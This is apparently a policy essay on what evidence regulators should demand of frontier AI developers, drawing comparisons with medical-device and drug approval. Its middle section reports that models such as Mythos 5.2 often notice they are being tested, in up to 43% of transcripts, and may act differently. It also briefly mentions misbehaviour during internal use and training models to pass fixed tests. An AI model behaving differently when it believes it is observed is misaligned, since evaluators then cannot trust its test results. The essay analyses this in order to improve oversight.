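If each of six companies has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, ten years without one are 94% likely. If each company's yearly chance is 1%, ten such years are still 55% likely. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 0.1% would take 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 500 years for the six companies. A developer therefore has to argue from the model's abilities, its behaviour in tests and the strength of its safeguards.

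Frontier models also change faster than researchers can study them. Between its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated June 9, and the card for their 5.2 versions, dated November 9, Anthropic published six cards, about one a month. By contrast, many hospitals used the first version of Epic's alarm for years, so a study of it stayed relevant. An annual audit of a company like Anthropic would cover about a dozen models, most of them already replaced. This is a good reason for Illinois to audit the company's conduct as well as ask about individual models.

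Unlike a sepsis alarm, a language model may notice that it is being tested and act differently. Anthropic has one AI system put its models through staged situations, then looks inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports strong signs of this in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 in July, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

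The size of the problem depends on assumptions. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it noticed a test, and normally the rest of the time, the true rate of bad behaviour would be:

measured rate ÷ (1 − 0.43) = 1.75 × measured rate

A correction that small would rarely change a decision. But the correction could be far larger for tests of the worst behaviour, which a model may recognise most easily because they look least like ordinary work. Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is, if it takes risks in a situation it believes to be fake. Anthropic could measure the effect of awareness by suppressing the signs of it inside the model and running the same situations again.

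Finally, with only six companies to compare, any difference between those that hire a strict auditor and those that don't could easily be due to chance. Researchers have many more medical devices to study. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted trials across 1,357 of them, and Lee and colleagues compared recalls.

### The case against medical-style proof

Some of these differences support an argument that requiring proof before release, as in drug approval, would be a mistake for frontier AI and not just difficult. An approval step is useful when harm begins at sale. Unlike a drug maker's staff, an AI developer's staff use a new product for weeks or months before the public does. Anthropic's October cases occurred during evaluations and internal use, so a regulator who examined models only before release would have come too late.

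A fixed list of tests would become outdated quickly. If a regulator had based an approval test on the 38 hard tasks that METR gave Mythos 5, the test might have needed replacing within months. Developers would train their models to pass it. Safety also depends on a model's safeguards and users, which are the only differences between Fable and Mythos. Gradual release, starting with vetted customers, lets a company learn from real use while few people are exposed.

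Delaying a safe model also withholds its benefits. A test before release is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *H* × *L* is greater than *p* × *B* × *T*, the same condition as for medical products. Suppose that 99 in 100 new models are safe, a 30-day test always catches the dangerous one, and people would otherwise take 30 days to notice the danger. The test is then worthwhile only if a dangerous model does more than 99 times as much harm in a day as a safe one does good. The misbehaviour that developers disclosed in 2026 falls far below that threshold, while a model that helped someone start an epidemic would far exceed it. Most disagreement about testing before release is about how likely the second kind of failure is, which evidence from medicine can't settle.

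The argument that testing delays release is strong against requiring a trial or an approval for every model, but much weaker against less demanding kinds of evidence. A developer can state which scores would count as failing before it trains a model. It can give outside testers the final version while its own staff are still checking it. It can also publish how many cases its monitors examined and what share of problems they are known to catch. None of these steps requires outcome data.

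Developers' claims about ordinary failures, such as how often a model invents facts or follows an instruction it should refuse, are more like medical claims. These failures are common enough to count, so an outsider with access to the model can check the developer's figure on new cases, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's.
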